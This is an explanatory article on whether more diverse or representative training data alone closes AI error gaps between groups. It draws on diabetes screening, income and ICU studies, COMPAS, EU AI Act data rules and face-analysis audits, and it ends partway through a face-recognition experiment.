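# Does better data coverage alone close AI performance gaps between groups?

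## What does it mean to say that better data would close a gap?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. Diabetes screening in the United States is an example. Doctors recommend screening only for people with at least a moderate risk of the disease, and a statistical model can estimate that risk from a patient's age and body mass index. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) built such a model from national survey data on 18,000 adults and set the cut-off for screening at a risk of 1.5%. A 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 has an estimated risk of about 1.15%, too low to be recommended for screening. Yet close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit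 from, and about 9% of White patients would be screened even though the expected downsides outweigh the benefits.

The usual remedy for a gap of this sort is to train the system on more diverse or more representative data, which Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) describe as "often touted" in *Representation Matters*. In the diabetes case, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues kept the same patients but gave the model each patient's race or ethnicity, and the systematic error disappeared. Adding that information could be called better data, but the phrase usually refers to data on more people or a different mix of people.

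### Errors, thresholds and base rates

A machine-learning model learns from a training set of examples. Each example pairs inputs, such as a photograph or a patient's age, with a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. Developers then run the model on a test set, a separate set of examples not used in training, and compare its predictions with the labels. The label may differ from the outcome of interest, which is what the user wants to know. For example, a hospital may want to find everyone who is ill but have records only of those a doctor diagnosed. If this mismatch is worse for one group than for another, the labels are biased, and a test set labeled the same way will not reveal the bias.

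A subgroup is a part of the population that shares an attribute such as sex, race, age, skin tone or language. A performance gap is the difference between two subgroups in a stated error measure and on a given test set. Whether there is a gap can depend on the measure chosen. The table gives invented results for a model that flags people who may have a disease, with 1,000 test cases from each of two groups.

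| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Ill, and flagged by the model | 180 | 70 |
| Ill, and missed (false negatives) | 20 | 30 |
| Healthy, but flagged (false positives) | 80 | 70 |
| Healthy, and not flagged | 720 | 830 |
| False negative rate (missed ÷ all ill) | 10% | 30% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged ÷ all healthy) | 10% | 7.8% |
| Overall error (all mistakes ÷ everyone) | 10% | 10% |

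The groups have the same overall error, with 100 mistakes each. But the model misses ill people in group B at three times the rate it does in group A. The rate of missed cases matters most when a disease is dangerous and treatable. The false positive rate may matter more when a positive result leads to an arrest or a risky operation.

Most models of this kind produce a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more ill people but also flags more healthy ones. The groups may also differ in their base rate, the share of people who have the outcome, for example 20% in group A and 10% in group B. Groups with different base rates usually also differ in how risk is distributed among their members, so a single threshold falls at a different point in each group's distribution.

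In the corrected diabetes model, which takes account of race and ethnicity, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients scored above the 1.5% screening cut-off. Among patients with diabetes, screening at that cut-off missed 1.7% of White patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues could equalise the two rates at 0.7% by using separate cut-offs, 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. They advise against this because doctors would then screen White patients at low risk and pass over Asian patients at higher risk. A gap in one error measure therefore need not mean that anyone is being treated badly. More survey respondents of the same kind would not remove this gap, because it comes from applying one cut-off to two populations with different spreads of risk.

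### Three meanings of "better data"

Data coverage means how many training examples a dataset has from each subgroup and how varied those examples are. People who call for better coverage may want more examples from a group, balanced data with equal numbers from every group, or representative data, in which each group's share matches its share of the population the system will serve. Suppose group A makes up 80% of a population and group B 20%, and a developer starts with 10,000 examples, only 500 of them from B.

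| Training set | Examples from A | Examples from B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 1,000 more from B | 9,500 | 1,500 | 13.6% |
| Representative, by adding | 9,500 | 2,375 | 20% |
| Balanced, by adding | 9,500 | 9,500 | 50% |
| Representative, by discarding | 2,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Balanced, by discarding | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Tripling the examples from B leaves the set neither representative nor balanced. The developer can also make the set representative or balanced by removing examples from A, without adding any from B. The model then has no new data about group B, and any narrowing of the gap may come from worse results for group A. The counts also don't measure variety. For example, 1,000 new photographs of ten people add much less than 1,000 photographs that each show a different person.

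Rolf and colleagues call a group's share of the training set its allocation, and they ask which allocation gives the lowest error across the whole population. That overall error is an average of the groups' errors, weighted by population share:

overall error = (share of A × error for A) + (share of B × error for B)

Under their model of how error falls with data, the best average accuracy comes from giving the minority more than its population share of the training set, provided that the same number of examples is equally useful in each group. Returns to data diminish, so an extra example helps most in the group that has the fewest, and this outweighs the minority's smaller weight in the average. A developer who cared only about average accuracy would still have a reason to over-sample small groups.

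### From a cause to a cure

"Better data would close the gap" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that poor coverage causes some gaps. A stronger claim is that adding coverage shrinks them. The strongest is that adding coverage is enough to close the gap, even if the labels, measuring instruments, chosen outcome, model and threshold stay the same.

People often treat evidence that better data narrows a gap as evidence that better data alone would close it. If a company collects more photographs and a gap falls from 30 percentage points to 10, it has learned that coverage helps, but not whether the last 10 points come from coverage that is still thin or from something that no number of photographs would change.

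Rolf and colleagues support the two weaker claims well. They note that after Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial face analysis, companies collected more data for the groups with the worst results and reduced the errors. In their own experiments, dataset composition was the most consistent determinant of performance. But they assume that the task is well specified and that the test data measure performance meaningfully for every group. When a system fails because of what someone chose to measure, or because the recorded quantity doesn't capture what it stands for, they expect more thorough data collection to do little without another intervention. Whether better coverage is enough therefore depends heavily on how often real systems meet both assumptions.

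### The argument over PULSE

The best-known argument about these claims took place on Twitter in June 2020. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a system that generates a sharp face to match a low-resolution photograph. On 20 June a user posted an example in which PULSE had turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. VentureBeat, a technology news site, described similar results for Muhammad Ali and for Asian women.

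Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Facebook's chief AI scientist at the time, commented that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the network had learned from mainly white faces, and that exactly the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room* reports that PULSE's developers also blamed racially imbalanced training data. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote Gender Shades and then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied to LeCun: "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She urged him to watch a conference tutorial in which she argued that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics.

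LeCun answered that he had never said "only". In his posts, collected by The Gradient, an online magazine about AI research, he lists five sources of bias: the data, the features, the architecture of the model, the objective function that training tries to optimise, and the way people deploy the system. He argued that data had become the primary source. Engineers used to design a model's input features by hand, whereas modern networks learn features from raw inputs, which in his view leaves far less room for bias in the design. He wrote that the most efficient cure was to "equalize the frequencies of categories of samples during training", which means using balanced data in the sense described above.

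Several researchers objected. Maxim Raginsky called this a bold assertion in need of proof, since what a system learns depends on its architecture, data, training algorithm and objective together. El Mahdi El Mhamdi offered a thought experiment in which PULSE is trained on the whole American population, with an objective that penalises squared error, and still makes almost everyone look white. He may have been wrong about the details, but the logic is sound, because a system given too few pixels will tend to produce common faces, and a perfectly representative sample of a mostly white country contains mostly white faces. Balanced data might do better, but as Alex Rubinsteyn remarked, the decision to balance is itself an algorithmic choice.

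LeCun and Gebru were partly arguing about different claims. LeCun's Senegal example makes a causal claim that changing the data, with everything else held fixed, changes the output. That is plausible for PULSE, but the example moves the errors from one group to another and does not describe a system that works for both. Gebru was objecting to the step from "data caused this" to "data is the problem", which others in the industry did take. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, had told VentureBeat shortly before that AI bias generally results from biased data. The exchange soon shifted to tone. LeCun closed a thread of 17 posts with a call for unemotional discussion, which many readers found condescending towards an expert in the field. By the end of the month, he had announced that he was leaving Twitter, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges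 on AI Bias* (2020).

### Hooker's case for looking at the model

The next year, Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google Brain, replied more fully to the data-first view in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). She argued, partly on practical grounds, against the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. To repair a dataset, developers need advance knowledge of which attribute matters and reliable records of it for every example, and they seldom have either. Datasets encode race and gender inconsistently, and people often find questions about them intrusive.

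Hooker also argues that some design choices add to the error on rare examples. Engineers often compress a model to run on cheaper hardware, by deleting some of its connections or storing its numbers less precisely. In experiments, Hooker and her colleagues found that compression reduces accuracy disproportionately for under-represented groups. Differential privacy, a family of techniques that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data, has a similar effect. She cites work in which it reduced accuracy most on darker-skinned faces and on tweets in African-American English. Stopping training early can also add to the error, because networks learn uncommon patterns late.

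In nearly all these examples, the design choice hurts a group that the training set already covers poorly. Hooker agrees that poor coverage causes gaps, and her evidence does not rule out that ample coverage would weaken many of the design effects. But she disputes that anyone can count on getting such coverage, and she considers changing the model less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. Rolf and colleagues found, however, that training methods that give extra weight to under-represented groups can help, but less than a well-composed training set does. Such a partial fix may still be the better choice if it takes less work.

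NIST, the US standards agency, considers human, institutional and societal factors to be significant but overlooked sources of AI bias, beyond the data and the model.

### "Sufficiently representative" data in EU law

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the quality of data used in "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for recruitment, credit scoring and medicine. Training, validation and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as far as possible free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose, according to *Article 10*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the provision. (Developers set validation data aside for tuning a model.) A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble applies the same standard to the labels, according to the copy by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

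The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation, reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), revises paragraphs 1 and 6 of Article 10 and deletes paragraph 5, but does not change the representativeness requirement in paragraph 3. Paragraph 5 had allowed providers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a keeps that permission and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. It applies only where the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. This partly addresses Hooker's practical objection, since measuring a gap between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group.

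The Act requires more than coverage. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers of high-risk systems must also have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting harmful biases. But paragraph 3 sets no minimum number of examples per group, and "sufficiently" is open to interpretation. A training set of 1,000 people with 200 from group B would match the invented population above, but 200 might still be far too few.

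Developers have some time to work out what the phrase requires. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards that should spell out the duties are late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still drafting the rest.

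## How does error for one group depend on the amount of data?

Whether 200 examples from a small group are enough depends on how fast the group's error falls with more examples and the level at which it stops falling. Statisticians have long split a model's error into parts that have different remedies. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) applies that split to the error gaps between groups.

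### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues write a group's expected error as a sum of three terms:

error for a group = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. Suppose two patients have the same age, diagnosis and test results, but one dies and the other recovers. A model given only those inputs will predict the same outcome for both and get one wrong. Bias is the error a model makes because its form doesn't suit the problem, as when a developer fits a straight line to a curved relationship. This technical sense of the word has nothing to do with prejudice. Variance is the error that comes from which examples happened to be in the training data. With few examples, a different sample of the same size would have produced a noticeably different model.

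The gap between two groups is then the sum of the differences, ignoring the sign:

gap = | (noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B) |

More examples reduce variance, which tends to be larger for a group with few examples. A more flexible model can reduce bias. Reducing noise requires recording new information about each person, such as another test result.

Unequal noise limits what the other remedies can do. Suppose the best possible model errs on 11% of group A and 5% of group B. Extra examples can bring a real model closer to those figures but not past them. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can have a zero gap on average unless it receives new information or performs worse than the best possible model. A developer could close the gap by making the model err on another 6% of group B, but that wouldn't help group A. In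 *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) proves a similar result for any kind of loss. A rule that serves both groups equally well has an overall loss at least as high as the lowest loss attainable for the harder group, so equal error rates in the example would be at least 11%.

There is some evidence that the same information often improves predictions more for one group than for another. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) covers 400 set-ups with 2018 US census data, each using a single fact, such as age or education, to predict the incomes of two groups in one state. The ratio between the groups' possible improvements ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, where 1 would mean the fact helped both equally. In North Dakota, age was roughly ten times more predictive for non-white workers than for white workers. These differences may be smaller in a model with many inputs, since one fact can make up for the weakness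 of another.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

A learning curve plots a model's error against the size of its training set. Chen and colleagues drew a separate curve for each group, fitted a formula to it, and used the formula to estimate the error with unlimited data. Each curve flattens out at the group's error floor, the error that remains however many more examples of the same kind a developer adds. This floor consists of the noise plus any bias that remains in the model.

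Their income study used 32,561 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey to train and test a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Among people who earned less, it wrongly predicted high earnings for 3% of women and 11% of men (false positives). When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap in missed high earners fell by 40%. Extending the fitted curves to unlimited records gives a remaining gap of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and about 8 in false positives. The false positive gap was already 8 points on the full dataset, so by this estimate more records would not narrow it.

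Chen and colleagues then examined which people accounted for the remaining gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, a much wider gap than in other occupations. They suggest that the available data may predict managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories could help.

The intensive-care study covered 25,879 adults at a Boston hospital. A model used the clinical notes from each patient's first 48 hours to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. White patients made up 71% of the dataset, but the model did best on Hispanic patients, who made up 3%, and worst on patients recorded as "Other", who made up 15%. Coverage cannot explain that order, and death rates alone cannot either, because Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but very different errors.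 Some of the gaps narrowed as the training set grew. But for cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and Chen and colleagues estimated that adding more patients would not reduce the error. They recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed histories instead.

In the most hopeful case, a model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, only 18% of which were of books by women. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Larger training sets with the same mix lowered both errors, but the gap remained. Chen and colleagues then kept the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and added only reviews of books by women. By the time the numbers were equal, the error for books by women had fallen far below the error for books by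 men.

The fitted floors in the book study were almost identical, at 0.0013 for women's books and 0.0011 for men's, and Chen and colleagues concluded that targeted collection might eliminate the gap. Floors that low are hard to believe, because they would mean that a model with enough reviews could predict ratings almost perfectly, even though two readers can write similar reviews and give different stars. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that floors are hard to estimate from training sets of practical size. The experiment with added reviews is better evidence because it measured a change instead of projecting one.

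All three studies take the recorded labels as correct. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave biased labels outside their scope.

### A formula for a group's error

Chen and colleagues' curves depend only on a group's own examples, but a model can also learn about one group from another. Rolf and colleagues add a term for this:

loss_g = σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Here loss_g is the error for group g, n_g is the number of training examples from that group, and n is the total from all groups. The term σ_g² n_g^(−p) shrinks as examples from the group are added, where σ_g sets the term's size and p sets how fast it falls. The term τ_g² n^(−q) works the same way, but shrinks as examples from any group are added. The last term, δ_g, is the error floor.

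Rolf and colleagues derive a formula of this form for a simple linear model in which groups share a slope but have different intercepts. For example, pay might rise with experience at the same rate in two groups but start at a different level. Records from both groups help the model learn the rate, but only a group's own records show its starting level.

To halve the own-group term, a developer needs 2^(1/p) times as many examples from the group, so an exponent p of 0.5 requires 4 times as many and a p of 0.2 requires 32 times as many. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and let the exponents differ by group. The table gives their values of p for four of the datasets, with the multiple calculated from each.

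| Task | Group | p | Own-group data needed to halve the term | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: moves by land or air | Animals | 0.47 | 4.4 times | 0.001 |
| | Vehicles | 0.54 | 3.6 times | 0.001 |
| Skin lesions: malignant or benign | Aged 55 and over | 0.20 | 32 times | 0 |
| | Under 55 | 0.13 | about 200 times | 0 |
| Book reviews: star rating | History | 0.074 | about 12,000 times | 0.41 |
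| | Fantasy | 0.020 | over a trillion times | 0 |
| Income above $50,000 | Women | 0.018 | over a trillion times | 0 |
| | Men | 0.21 | 27 times | 0.16 |

The tasks use different error measures, so the floors are comparable only within a task. In the photograph task, a group's error depends almost entirely on the number of examples from that group, and it falls quickly as they are added. For book reviews, the total number of reviews matters more than the number from the genre in question. In the skin-lesion task, images from older patients reduce error for younger patients, but images from younger patients do little to reduce error for older ones.

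These numbers are rough. The fitted floor for fantasy reviews is zero with a standard deviation of 0.72, which rules out almost nothing, and Rolf and colleagues caution against reading the estimates literally. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried fitting similar curves to other data, but small changes in the data altered the fits substantially, so they used straight lines instead. The line was flat for some groups. For example, their chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the final stage of training included any.

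The formula also assumes that extra data never hurt. In the skin-lesion collection, one source supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all showing benign lesions. When Rolf and colleagues left that source out, the model's score on images from the other sources rose from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 1 means the model ranks every malignant lesion above every benign one.

### Equal and unequal floors

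An invented example shows how the floor affects the gap. Both groups have σ² = 4, p = 0.5 and τ = 0, so the own-group term is 4 divided by the square root of the group's number of examples. This term is 4/40 = 0.10 for group A, which has 1,600 examples, and 4/200 = 0.02 for group B, which has 40,000. B's floor is 0.05. The table compares the gap when A's floor is also 0.05 with the gap when A's floor is 0.11. A negative gap means B has the higher error.

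| Examples from A | Examples from B | Error for B | Error for A, floor 0.05 | Gap | Error for A, floor 0.11 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 40,000 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 6,400 | 40,000 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | 40,000 | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

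With equal error floors, the gap starts at 0.08 and disappears when the groups have equal amounts of data. With unequal floors, it starts at 0.14 and is still 0.06 when the amounts are equal. If only A's data then grow without limit, the gap falls to 0.04. If B's data also grow without limit, it widens to 0.06, the difference between the floors.

Quadrupling A's examples cuts the gap by 0.05 in both cases. A developer who saw only that improvement could not tell which case applied.

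### Dividing a fixed number of examples

Most developers can afford only so many examples and have to decide how to divide them. The formula yields the division that minimises overall error. Write γ_g for a group's share of the population and α_g for its share of the training set. If p is the same for every group, the only part of the overall error that depends on the division is

sum over groups of γ_g σ_g² (α_g n)^(−p)

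At the best division, moving an example from one group to another cannot reduce this sum, so a slightly larger share must be worth the same in every group. The benefit of a slightly larger share for group g is proportional to γ_g σ_g² α_g^(−(p+1)). Setting these benefits equal, and making the shares add up to 1, gives

α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity over all groups)

With p = 1 and the same σ in every group, each group's best allocation is proportional to the square root of its population share. For a minority of 10% and a majority of 90%, the square roots are 0.316 and 0.949, so the minority should supply 0.316 ÷ (0.316 + 0.949), or 25%, of the sample. With p = 0.5, it should supply 19%.

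The next table compares three divisions for p = 1. It shows only the part of the error that a group's own data can remove, in units of σ²/n.

| Minority's allocation | Minority's error | Majority's error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 10 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% (lowest overall error) | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% (balanced) | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Representative and balanced data give the same overall error here, but the minority's error is five times as high with representative data as with balanced data. The division with the lowest overall error still leaves the minority with three times the majority's error. A developer who wants a small gap should therefore collect a different dataset from one who wants high average accuracy. The formula for α_g does not include the floors, so a group gets no extra examples for having a high floor.

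The formula needs values for σ and p, which Rolf and colleagues estimated from a pilot sample in one experiment. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) complicates the rule by studying a linear model that has to serve two groups. The best sampling plan for this model resembles Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics under which researchers sample more heavily from groups that vary more and that matter more to the objective. The best plan moves closer to sampling the groups equally if the link between inputs and outcomes differs strongly between them and the developer doesn't know in advance how the inputs are distributed. The paper also shows that limited data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's.

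The exact proportions of subgroups in the data may matter little near the best mix. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated a simplified model's accuracy for almost 118,000 mixes of four subgroups, weighting each subgroup equally in the test. Accuracy was 0.921 for the balanced mix and at least 0.918 for the best tenth of all mixes.

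### Unequal base rates

As in the diabetes example, differences in risk between groups can produce gaps that no amount of data would remove. The best-known dispute over such a gap is about COMPAS, a tool that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of Black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

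Both findings can be true at once, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why. The error rates of any yes-or-no classification obey this identity:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

Precision is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

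In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose a tool flags 70% of those who will reoffend in each group and is right about 65% of the people it flags. Among 1,000 Black defendants, it correctly flags 357 of the 510 who reoffend and wrongly flags 192 of the other 490, a false positive rate of 39%. Among 1,000 white defendants, it correctly flags 273 of the 390 who reoffend and wrongly flags 147 of the other 610, a rate of 24%. Since the tool is equally precise in both groups and flags the same share of reoffenders, the gap in false positive rates comes from the different base rates.

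Many tools output a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a score is calibrated if, within each group, about 20% of people with a score of 20% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that a calibrated score can meet two further conditions only if the outcome is equally common in both groups or prediction is perfect. The conditions are that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that people without it do too. A score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the outcome is almost equally common in both groups or prediction is nearly perfect.

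*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows this result geometrically. When scores are calibrated and a group's false positive rate is plotted against its false negative rate (both averaged over scores), the group falls on a straight line whose slope depends on its base rate. The lines for groups with different base rates meet only where both error rates are zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume the tool has the true probability for every combination of inputs, which is more than any real dataset could provide. Adding data on more people of the same kind therefore cannot remove the conflict. Better inputs can ease it by bringing the tool's predictions closer to perfect.

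Under the theorem, a developer can still equalize error rates between groups by giving up calibration. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers another option, in which the score must be calibrated but only the yes-or-no decisions based on it must have equal error rates. Both options are choices about how to build and use a score, and neither depends on collecting more data.

### Larger census datasets

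If floors and base rates matter in practice, some gaps should persist in very large datasets. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found a gap that did. They reconstructed the 1994 income data behind Chen and colleagues' study, built a successor from 2018 census data with the same $50,000 threshold, and trained gradient-boosted decision trees on each dataset.

| | 1994 data | 2018 data |
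|---|---|---|
| Records | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Overall accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| High-earning white people correctly identified | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| High-earning Black people correctly identified | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

When the dataset grew 32-fold, the model got better at finding high earners in both groups, but the gap between the groups widened by 3.3 points. Ding and colleagues attribute the gap's persistence to social inequality. The groups have different base rates, and any model limited to the available facts will still make many errors.

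More than a million records were not enough to close the gap, but the comparison does not show that the extra records widened it, because the year and the survey changed along with the amount of data. The $50,000 threshold used for the label also changed in meaning. An income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile in 1994, and at the 88th among Black people, whereas about 37% of the people in the 2018 data earned more than that.

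Chen and colleagues' income study, in which the gap between women and men narrowed, does not contradict this. They started from 1,000 records, where variance is large and extra data help most, while Ding and colleagues started from nearly 50,000, where a learning curve has usually begun to flatten. Chen and colleagues also projected that a gap would remain.

Ding and colleagues contrast census records with tasks such as image recognition, where they take the lowest possible error to be zero. They argue that in those tasks, larger and more representative datasets eventually push every group's error towards zero, closing the gaps. This is plausible for clear photographs with undisputed answers, but less so when a photograph is too dark to settle the question or experts disagree about what it shows.

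## Did more diverse training faces close the gaps in face analysis?

Face analysis is a good test of Ding and colleagues' expectation that larger and more representative datasets close gaps in image recognition, but it covers different tasks. Gender classification labels a face as male or female, while face recognition decides whether two images show the same person. The best-known evidence that gaps can shrink comes from gender classification, but much of the evidence that balanced data are not enough comes from recognition. News coverage generally failed to distinguish the two, according to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame.

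### Gender Shades and the re-audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4% of the people in two existing test sets, so Buolamwini and Gebru built one with 21.3%. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type 1 (lightest) to type 6 (darkest).

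All three companies then released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. The table gives the share of faces that each classifier labeled wrongly, excluding faces it failed to detect.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, May 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
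|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

The gap in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. None of the narrowing came from worse results for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate at every company, but at Microsoft this was now only about four mistakes among roughly 270 women.

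Default camera settings often suit lighter skin, so photographs of darker faces may contain less usable detail, which would raise the error floor. Buolamwini and Gebru had checked this by looking only at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that subset and nobody else, so differences between countries' photographs could not fully explain the gap. The re-audit's 2018 results are stronger evidence, because Microsoft's new classifier misclassified only about 1.5% of the darker-skinned women in the same benchmark. The error floor for them on these portraits can't be much higher than that.

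It could be higher for other photographs, because the parliamentarians posed for their portraits, mostly facing the camera in good light. Raji and Buolamwini also warn that the companies may have tuned their systems to this benchmark. The auditors had not shared the dataset, but the original paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild it, and IBM built a replica.

In its own test, IBM measured an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors measured 17.0%. IBM counted only predictions made with more than 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted whichever label had the higher score. A customer who discards uncertain predictions would therefore see a smaller gap than one who uses them all, but some faces would be left without a label.

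### What IBM and Microsoft changed

The companies gave data much of the credit. Microsoft wrote in its announcement that AI technologies are "only as good as the data used to train them". Its engineers had expanded and revised their training and benchmark datasets and started collecting more data with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, but they had also improved the classifier.

IBM also changed both its training data and its model. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems* quotes Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, who said that the new model used half a million images "with balanced types" and a different, "much more robust" neural network. Raji and Buolamwini found Face++ the least responsive of the three companies, but they looked only at English-language sources.

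To separate the effect of the data from that of the model, a company would have to train its old network on the new data and its new network on the old data. Neither company's statement includes such a comparison. The re-audit therefore shows that companies could shrink these gaps quickly once they tried. Its results are consistent with a large role for data, but they don't show that data alone shrank the gaps. IBM's result also suggests that balanced data is not enough, since its new model still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women.

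Better coverage of a group can mean taking more biometric data from people in that group. IBM responded to the audit by building another dataset, Diversity in Faces, from photographs on the image-sharing site Flickr. The people in the photographs had not consented to appear in a face recognition dataset.

### Two kinds of recognition error

Raji and Buolamwini caution against assuming that progress in gender classification carries over to face recognition, where the errors are different. A face matcher turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists to produce a similarity score, and reports that the photographs show the same person if the score is above a decision threshold. It makes a false match when it reports that two different people are the same person, and a false non-match when it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

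A false non-match may lock someone out of their own phone, while a false match may let a stranger in. In its security guide for the iPhone X, Apple put the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone at about 1 in 1,000,000. Some Chinese users soon reported that their phones unlocked for other people.

Women tend to get more false matches and more false non-matches than men. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, tested ArcFace, a leading open-source matcher. On three sets of photographs taken under controlled conditions, a threshold that produced about 1 false match in 100,000 comparisons for men produced about 1 in 10,000 for women. Operators usually apply a single threshold to everyone, so women would get false matches at about ten times the rate for men. A higher threshold for women could equalize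 the rates, but it would also increase their false non-matches, which were already more common than men's.

ArcFace's training data were only about 27% female, which made poor coverage an obvious possible cause of the gap between men and women. Albiero and colleagues trained two new matchers, each on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of images of each. For both matchers, the scores of same-person and different-person pairs were still closer together for women than for men, which makes the two kinds of pairs harder to tell apart. The pattern persisted when the researchers tested only photographs with neutral expressions, level heads or uncovered foreheads. Leaving out photographs of women wearing makeup narrowed the difference somewhat. This raised women's scores for same-person pairs, as expected, but also raised their scores for different-person pairs.

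### Training on seven mixes of men and women

A larger experiment tested whether some other mix would work better. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, made seven training sets from each of two large collections of web photographs. One was the full collection, and another was a balanced version made by removing men. The other five were smaller sets of equal size, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. They trained a matcher on each set with each of three loss functions (training objectives), for a total of 42 matchers.

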